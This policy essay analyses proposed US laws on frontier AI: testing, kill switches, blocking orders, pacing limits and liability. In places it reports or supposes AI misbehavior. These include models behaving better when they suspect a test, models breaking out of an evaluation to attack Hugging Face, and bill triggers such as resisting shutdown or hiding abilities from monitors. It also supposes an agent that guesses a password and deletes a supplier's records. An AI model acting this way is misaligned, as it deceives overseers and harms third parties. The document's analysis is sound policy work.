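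A law might pass any model that misbehaves in at most 2% of tests. Suppose a model takes 1,000 tests, suspects it is being tested in 960 of them, and misbehaves in 10 of those, about 1%. In the other 40 it misbehaves in 4, or 10%. Its overall rate is 1.4%, so it passes. If it rarely suspects a test when working for customers, 10% could be the better guide to how often it misbehaves for them. But with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 24%, and those cases may also be unusual in other ways.

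A single pass mark therefore hides the most useful information. Evaluators should report results separately for tests that the model appeared to recognize, and compare those results with records of the model's behavior in real use. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and saw somewhat more misbehavior in some tests. An outsider who can only send the model questions can't run that experiment, so a statute should specifically provide for internal access.

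Failed tests are still informative. If a model helps design a pathogen even after detecting signs that it is being watched, a regulator has good reason to act. A pass is much weaker evidence, and a law that treats it as proof of safety would certify models that haven't been shown to be safe. Some risks have no accepted test at all. Khan includes among these loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI.

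### Whether CAISI could do the work

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. According to FedScoop, Congress has never formally authorized it, so a Commerce Secretary can reshape or close it without a vote. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overhead, that would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing.

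The June draft would write CAISI into law, using text from an earlier bipartisan bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the 2024 figure, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. CAISI could also collect fees from auditors and large developers, and pay experts more than the usual federal scale. Only part of its budget would go to licensing auditors, because it would also have to write voluntary standards, evaluate models, and support tools that detect AI-generated content.

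The July bill appropriates no money and gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Developers would pay a fee, but it would cover only the cost of running a public register. If five companies are in the top tier, the office would receive at least 10 verifiers' reports a year, 10 company responses and normally 20 quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. A small expert team could read 40 documents properly, but it would also have to write three sets of rules in its first 180 days and review every incident report.

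The SAFE AI Act would require much more, because government evaluators would test models themselves before both internal and public use. The number of testers needed depends on what counts as a new model. If five companies each produced 12 new versions a year and each test occupied four people for three weeks, the 60 tests would take 720 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time testers working 45 weeks a year. Testing every weekly internal update would mean 260 tests and about 69 testers, at roughly $21 million a year before computing costs. The June draft's $100 million would cover either staff, but the larger one would cost twice the institute's entire 2024 budget.

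Hiring testers may be harder than funding the tests, since people who can do this work can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. The sponsors could reduce the workload by requiring a full test only when a version is meaningfully more capable or gets new permissions, and a short automated check otherwise.

The law also needs a rule for tests that run late. OpenAI's proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but as Khan points out, the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed and fell behind, models could be released before their evaluations were finished. If the law instead made developers wait indefinitely, the same shortage would in effect ban releases. A fixed deadline with one extension, paid for by a fee that brings in more testers, would limit both problems.

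## Giving government the power to stop a model

Proposals differ over whether the government should be able to stop a release based on an evaluator's findings. OpenAI's proposal would have CAISI recommend changes but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Eight days later, Anthropic published a framework modeled on aviation regulation. As Khan describes it, the framework would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests.

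The bills in Congress contain four powers. The MONITOR Act uses licensing, which requires approval before release. A blocking order lets officials stop the release of a particular model they find dangerous, while other models need no approval. An emergency order stops a model that people are already using. A shutdown duty requires developers to keep a working off switch, because without one they might be unable to obey an order.

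| Power | Where it appears | What sets it off | Who has to prove something | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | MONITOR Act | A plan to release | The developer, that the model is acceptable | The model stays unreleased |
| Blocking order | Senate draft, SAFE AI Act | A finding of danger | The government, that the model is unsafe | The developer releases it |
| Emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act, July FRONTIER Act | An incident or imminent catastrophic risk | The government, that the trigger has occurred | The model stays in use |
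| Shutdown duty | AI Kill Switch Act | Selling access to a covered model | The developer, that the switch works | The duty still applies |

Whether a model can be released can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law tolerates a serious failure in at most 0.1% of tasks, and a model has passed 1,000 tests without one. As in the earlier testing example, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the tests don't establish whether it meets the limit. A licensing office would refuse the model if the developer had to prove compliance, but a government that had to prove a violation couldn't block it. To get a license, the developer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

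### The Senate's duty of care

The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September would let the government block a model, a decision companies could challenge in federal court, and would impose a duty of care on developers. The senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had published no text by mid-September, so the standard of proof and any deadline for a decision remained open (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

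Negligence law already has a rough test for reasonable steps. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. In the earlier two-company example, testing costs $1 billion and removes a 10% chance of a $50 billion accident, which is an expected loss of $5 billion, so a reasonable company would test. It would have to count harm to outsiders as well as to itself, and the customers it could win by releasing early would not excuse skipping the tests.

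The result depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If the company puts the chance of an accident at 1%, the expected loss falls to $500 million and the same test no longer seems worth its cost. Nobody can yet measure this probability well. Congress could reduce disputes by requiring a few specific precautions of every covered developer and using the duty of care for everything else.

A general duty can require better tests as researchers invent them, without a new statute, but a developer learns only afterward whether its precautions were enough. Courts normally judge negligence after somebody has been hurt, whereas the Senate draft would let officials judge it before release, when there is less evidence.

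The scope may also be narrow. Stan reports that Cruz described the talks as covering biological and nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats, it would leave out the computer break-ins that made Congress pay attention.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the June reporting bill. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that buys about 1.8 × 10^26 operations. If chip rental prices halved, the threshold would rise to 3.6 × 10^26, although the Homeland Security Secretary would have to update the definitions every year. For the bill to apply, the company must also offer the model to others and have earned at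 least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off all its users or a single account, and shut it down completely. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, would write the rules within 90 days. The agency would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. A hospital or power company might depend on the model, so switching it off without warning could itself be dangerous.

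The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. That means one of four things:

- The model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
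- Its developer or operator lost control of it.

This trigger comes too late for some dangers and is too easily met by minor events. Even if an evaluator showed that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, the Secretary would have to wait for an incident. Yet the bill defines loss of control as any case in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, so an AI sales agent that offered customers unauthorized discounts might qualify. The bill does require a proportionate response, which would give a court grounds to overturn a shutdown ordered over discounts.

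It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's models were in an internal evaluation when they broke out, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. The government could argue that the exclusion ended once the models left the controlled environment. But one of them was unreleased, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so it was not yet a product offered to third parties. Congress should state that the testing exclusion ends as soon as a model affects a system outside the test, and extend the bill to unreleased models.

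If the Secretary orders a shutdown on March 1, 2027, the company has until March 3 to ask for reconsideration. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until March 8 to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company has until April 30 to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiration date for the order. A mistaken order could therefore keep a product off the market for months. Congress could make each order lapse after 14 days unless a judge finds that the evidence justifies extending it.

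A company that defied an order could owe a fine of $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $185 million a day, so a successful model could earn more than the fine by staying online. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and ignoring a court is much riskier than paying a fine. The maximum fine should still exceed what the model earns.

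The bill requires the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree. All three are political appointees. The bill's catch, according to Stan (2026) in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, is that the Trump administration would decide when to shut down a model. Future administrations would have the same power, so members of both parties have reason to want a written technical finding from career staff before any order takes effect.

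### What the government did in June 2026

The government had already stopped two models before Lieu introduced his bill. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump delayed an executive order on advanced AI after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April, saying he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmed-down version in early June.

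The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Officials use classified tests to decide which models qualify. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that public release usually comes after the partner stage, so the wait can exceed 30 days. The order expressly bars officials from turning the review into mandatory licensing.

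On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos open to the public. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

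Amazon researchers had found that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards to identify software vulnerabilities and learn how to exploit them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. Anthropic replied that models already on the market carried the same risks, and that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

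The department partly relented on June 26. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed listed trusted organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on Anthropic on June 30, and both Anthropic models were available again on July 1.

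The table sets the June directive beside the two blocking powers whose terms are clearest.

| | June 12 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | A listed incident that has occurred | A model judged unsafe |
| Standard of proof | None specific to AI models | None stated | Not settled |
| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | The government, with a possible role for the Commerce Secretary |
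| Time limit | None; lasted 18 days | None | Not settled |
| Appeal | Very limited court review | Secretary, then federal appeals court | Federal court |

### A licensing system in practice

In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that these steps together amounted to licensing. Although no rule requires a developer to ask permission, one that refuses the voluntary review now knows Commerce can take its product off the market within a day. OpenAI also limited a major release because officials asked it to. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, likewise calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. Some critics had expected this when Trump signed the order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* includes the complaint that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure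 for a model licensing regime".

The licensing label describes the pressure on companies better than it describes the procedure. A licensing office has to answer each application, and a company that meets its conditions is entitled to a license. Developers in 2026 had no assurance that they would receive an answer or that meeting set conditions would secure approval.

The legal basis was also weak. In AI, export controls had mostly covered chips. President Biden briefly added model weights to the control list, but Trump rescinded that rule. As Lawfare explained in June, that month was the first time the government had enforced export controls over access to a model. It is uncertain whether a foreigner who types questions into a model on an American server has received an export at all. An essay for the Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce's own export bureau has said potential access to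 information does not count as releasing it. Phillips-Robins, an expert quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

A statute could make the process more predictable by setting out the conditions for release and a deadline for each decision. Without either, customers can't know whether a model will still be available next month. One industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The improvised approach was fast, which an official would value in a real emergency. A statutory emergency order could be just as fast if it took effect immediately, with a judge reviewing it within days.

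Courts would also have a clearer role. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the directive ended before a court was likely to rule.

Licensing by statute has its own constitutional problem. When the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model licensing bill in 2024, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. If it is, the closest precedent may be *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films. The Court required a short deadline, a prompt ruling by a judge, and a censor who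 carries the burden of proof. A law that makes developers prove their models safe would have trouble meeting the last condition, while a blocking order would have less.

Favoritism is harder to rule out under either approach. Just Security noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. Some observers suspected retaliation. The Amazon report is a possible innocent explanation, and the administration pressured OpenAI two weeks later, which is some evidence against retaliation. But when officials publish neither a standard nor their reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a fair decision from a vindictive one. The June 26 list also let officials choose which of Anthropic's customers could buy its best model.

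A license written into law can still have this problem. The 2024 model bill would have required separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment, with a new application for each substantial change. Officials would have scored applicants partly on their reputation. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a commentary that welcomed much of the bill, warned that such discretion could be used to deny Elon Musk a permit or keep out newcomers. A safer law would limit officials to considering evidence about the model and its safeguards, and make them publish how long each company waits for a decision.

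### The queue for review

Any system of review before release has to keep up with the developers. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. The average number under review equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the length of a review:

4 models ÷ 49 days × 30 days = 2.4 models

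If five developers kept that pace, about 149 models would arrive for review each year, and about 12 would be under review at any time. The earlier staffing example assumed 60 tests a year. With four people spending three weeks on each test, 149 tests would require about 40 full-time testers instead of 16.

Now suppose each review occupies a team for the full 30 days, and the agency has ten teams. About 12.2 models arrive every 30 days, and the agency finishes reviewing ten. If the law lets developers release a model once the deadline passes, 18% of models, or about 27 a year, are released without a finished evaluation. If developers have to wait instead, about 13 models are in line after six months, and a new one waits 40 days for its review to begin, rising to 82 days after a year.

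Thirteen teams could keep up with this average rate. At four people a team and $300,000 a person, the three extra teams would cost $3.6 million a year, excluding computing, which is very little compared with the harm from either delay or an unexamined dangerous model. The agency would also need some spare capacity, because competitors often release models close together.

Release by default would also let a developer with a doubtful model submit it when the teams were busiest and wait for the deadline to pass. A limited extension of the deadline, which Khan suggests for OpenAI's plan, would make this harder. Congress could also separate models by risk. Every model would get a short screening in its first week, and those with no warning signs could go on sale at the deadline. A model that showed a dangerous ability would stay on hold until a named official decided, and the developer could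 ask a court to force a decision.

The definition of a new model will affect the queue more than staffing will. If only one release in four differs enough to need a full review, the number under review falls from 12 to three.

### Models an order can't reach

A rule tied to public release starts too late for models that developers use themselves. Suppose a company uses a new model on its own software for 90 days, then submits it for a 30-day review. The model will have operated for four months before any official decides whether it is safe, and the company will have broken no rule. During that time, the model could break into other systems, as OpenAI's models did, or help train its successor. The June executive order has this gap because its review window is tied to sharing the model with partners, and the Kill Switch Act has the same gap because it covers only models offered to others.

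The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by requiring tests before internal use, but this could take the much larger testing staff estimated earlier. A rule that needs fewer staff would apply when a model first leaves a sealed test environment, for example when it gets access to the internet or to the company's own code. The developer would notify the agency and confirm that its monitoring and off switch worked, and the full review could wait until release.

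Open-weight models are harder to stop. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can turn it off for everyone, but it can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The government could order the developer and American hosting companies to delete their copies, but it couldn't find all the others, many of which would be abroad. Stolen weights pose the same problem.

Approval before publication is the only one of the four powers that could work for these models, because published weights can't be recalled. A legislator who opposes licensing for products that a company can withdraw could still support requiring a license to publish the weights of the most capable models. Much of the harm from a wrong refusal would fall on researchers and small companies that build on free models. The rule also wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing an equally capable model, and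 an American order couldn't recall copies of that model either.

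## Deciding whether to limit the pace of development

A limit on pace applies to the process that produces a company's models, while an order that blocks a release applies to only one model. The limit could restrict how fast models become more capable, how much computing power goes into developing them, or how much of the research AI may do without people. A regulator could correctly approve five models and still lose track of the danger, because tests that worked on the first may not work on the fifth.

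The main reason to limit the pace of development is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, wrote in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days. Each new model could pass its own tests while people gradually lost control of the process. Much of this would also happen inside the company, before there was any release to block.

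### What each proposal would forbid

The table starts with the mildest proposal.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call, September 2026 | Nothing by itself; it asks for a joint slowdown | No single body |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Nothing by law; companies would promise not to pass a capability limit without adequate safeguards | The companies |
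| SAFE AI Act draft | Exceeding bounds on capability growth or research inputs, or falling below a required level of human oversight | CAISI |
| California's SB 27 and AB 1 | Using more computing power for frontier research than the state allows, or training or using a model that the state has suspended | Office of Emergency Services |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligent AI, and continuing advanced development during a pause | Congress |

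Before any of these, the industry's own employees had made a milder request in their July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the ability to slow down but not a pause, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September, Amodei went further and called for a joint slowdown, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

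On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Two companies could therefore sign the agreement and later disagree about whether either had broken it.

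The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into building their models, and require a level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But the draft would ban nothing until CAISI acted, and CAISI could leave the power unused if it saw no danger. The draft also has companies "specify" the bounds, so the final text should let CAISI reject any that are too loose to slow development.

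The draft's phrase "meaningful human oversight" needs an equally careful definition. If AI agents propose 10,000 changes to a company's training code each day, and 50 researchers each spend six hours reviewing them, each change gets an average of 108 seconds of attention. People would approve every change but understand few of them. A better rule would list the decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting a large training run or altering the software that monitors the agents.

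California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, would let the Office of Emergency Services limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. According to Newsweek, the office could also delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require companies to reserve a minimum share of computing power for reducing risk. Under AB 1, the ASSURE Act, the office could suspend a model's training, use or release. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that lawmakers said their package would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The powers that Newsweek lists are milder than a moratorium because they would let officials stop such work but wouldn't require them to.

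The Sanders-Casar ban would leave officials much less choice. Outlawing superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because a company may not know that a training run will produce it until the run is over. The pause would stop the work earlier, but Congress would have to define which work counts as advanced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one way to do this, by limiting training computation and prohibiting certain research. People would keep access to today's safe AI applications, so a pause would not have to shut down existing products.

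### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability growth needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in unfamiliar text after its first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so a lower score is better.

OpenAI reports loss, the logarithm of perplexity. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the most recent of these models.

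Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If that is right, a single score for how well a model predicts can track the source of many abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test. The score also improves when a company finds a better training method, which a count of computation would not show.

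Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, so a cautious legislator might set the limit at 0.70. It is hard to say when that limit would start to constrain developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent rate but 2.7 years at the earlier one.

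The recent rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) thinks the jump came from OpenAI applying two years of accumulated research at once, after failing to scale up the first stage of training during that time. If so, the company can't repeat it every year.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, because that happens after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but Kaplan's figures put them at 127 and 142.5 on a capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants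 Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in those years.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he said "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained that way may learn to get high scores without doing what people wanted.

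Companies could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model assigns Z zero probability, its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains one, and it would comply with any rule against low perplexity. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as an odd way of dividing text into tokens.

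Some of these problems have partial solutions. As Kaplan noted, companies' scores are not comparable today because each company tests its models on its own private code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. They support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but they prefer other ways of slowing development.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a limit might slow progress. Among 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on a capability index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Progress under a limit would therefore continue at about 52% of its normal speed, and a year's worth would take about 23 months. The plausible range is 35% to 75%,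 and Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading closed models. If a law capped everything before reinforcement learning, companies would probably put more effort into that stage, which would weaken the limit further.

### Limits on computing power

Computing power is easier to verify than perplexity because inspectors can count the chips it requires. But a fixed limit on training computation, like a fixed coverage threshold, becomes looser as methods improve.

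Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains in training efficiency by training small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the computation it would have needed in 2019 for the same result. At that rate, about 1.9 times a year, a limit on training computation meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by almost half every year. The largest of these models used only a ten-millionth of the computation in the American threshold, so efficiency may improve at a different rate for frontier models.

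SB 27 would limit computing power for all research, which should include reinforcement learning and failed experiments as well as the first stage of training. How the limit is stated would matter a lot. Suppose a company has 1 million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. Limiting research to 30% of the company's chips would cut that to 300,000. Once the company bought another million chips, though, 30% would be 600,000, and it could use as many chips for research as it did before the limit. A limit stated as an amount of computing power would avoid this problem.

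Officials would also have to decide what counts as research. A company could run the same model for paying customers and for its own engineers, and report nearly all of that computing as serving customers. The bill would make such misreporting harder to hide by requiring monthly reports on how companies divide their computing power, and independent verification of those reports.

### What could happen in 18 months

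Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules, presumably including its limits on pace, would start 18 months after the bill became law. On November 20, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. If that rate held:

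18 months ÷ 3.6 months = 5 doublings

2^5 = 32

METR found that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. Multiplying that by 32 gives 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. The table shows the result if progress were slower.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | Task length, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 6 months | 3 | 8 times | 216 hours |
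| 12 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 76 hours |

The first row assumes that the recent rate continues for a year and a half. A shortage of chips, money or good training tasks could slow it, and more help from AI with research could speed it up. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and progress on them may not carry over to work whose results are hard to check.

A model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous. It is also far from reliable if it succeeds only half the time, since it would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. But even in the slowest case, task length nearly triples before the rules begin, so CAISI could be applying limits that it designed for much weaker models.

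Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, which sponsors both California bills, wrote that full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027, though he stressed that this was uncertain. If he is right, it could begin before the SAFE AI Act's main rules take effect, even if the bill became law in January.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would be available almost at once, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give officials only 90 days to write its rules. These powers deal with a model after someone has recognized the danger, so they would not limit the research leading up to it. Congress could add a temporary rule that starts on the day the law passes. It would require companies to notify CAISI before letting AI systems run a whole research cycle, from choosing experiments to training the next model, and it would require a named person to approve each large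 training run. The rule would expire when CAISI's permanent rules took effect.

### Objections to slowing down

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is that it delays the benefits of AI. Lehane, who wants shared standards for when development should slow or stop, also expects advanced AI to speed up the development of medicines and expand economic opportunity. Suppose, as an invented example, that better models would save 100,000 lives a year, so a six-month delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 50 million people, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as it cut that chance by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure the real numbers well, and a delay reduces the risk only if people use the time, for example to improve how they monitor models.

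Supporters of limits can reply that hospitals and businesses would keep the models they already have and continue to find new uses for them. SB 27 would restrict computing for research but not computing for customers. This reply answers most of the economic objection well, but it doesn't help a patient whose disease only a more capable model could help cure.

A limit also gives an advantage to developers who ignore it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no single company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said the pause came at "a real competitive cost". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by then AI executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint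 on the whole field. A federal law would remove the disadvantage among American companies by binding all of them. It would not bind developers in China, so the case for a strict limit depends partly on how close they are to American companies and whether their government would agree to a similar limit.

A fixed ceiling lets slower companies catch up with the leader, while a limit on the rate of growth preserves the leader's advantage. Under either limit, researchers could keep discovering better methods that the law does not yet let them use. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company could then advance very quickly by breaking the rule, and that thieves could pass the unused methods to others. They would also limit research into better methods, but that would be much harder to police than the number of chips. They still think the delay would probably be worthwhile because it gives people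 more time to prepare.

Compliance may also be hard to verify. Even with deep access to Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence about how fast the company was advancing had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained uncertain. A court would struggle to decide whether a company's capabilities had grown by 20% or 30% in a year.

Limits on computing power are less open to this objection. The proposed international agreement relies on tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them, because its drafters assume that governments won't trust one another. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies. A law could make only the limit on research computing binding, and have those evaluators use perplexity and capability tests to advise when to tighten or relax it. A company would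 then know whether it was complying, even while experts disagreed about how capable its models were.

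## Deciding who pays when a model causes harm

Limits on computing power and orders that stop a model both require officials to judge in advance what is too dangerous. Liability leaves that judgment to the company, which pays for the damage if it judges badly. The Trump administration prefers this approach. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

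Existing law may not make a model's creators liable. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies have to secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

### What an injured stranger has to prove

Suppose a developer sells access to a frontier model, and a software firm adapts the model into an agent that tracks deliveries. A freight company runs the agent, and a dispatcher there asks the agent to find out why a shipment is late. The agent guesses a password, logs in to a parts supplier's computers and deletes the supplier's order records while searching them. The supplier loses $12 million. It has no contract with the developer, the software firm or the freight company, and it didn't know the agent existed.

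To win a negligence suit against the developer, the supplier has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer was careless, and that the carelessness caused a loss the law compensates. Even whether the loss qualifies is uncertain, because many state courts don't let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence, and courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

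Carelessness is hard to show because nobody at the developer told the agent to break in. The supplier has to identify something a reasonable developer would have done differently, such as running another test, and the industry has few agreed standards. Hawthorne argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from agents. Under negligence, a developer could take every sensible precaution and owe nothing for the damage its agents still do.

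The supplier must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented this break-in. Rerunning the model may prove little, because it can act differently when given the same request. *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* (Charles, 2026) points out that when several automated systems contribute to a decision, nobody may have recorded the evidence connecting the harm to one company's carelessness. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep records of what their agents do and letting courts presume causation when those records are missing.

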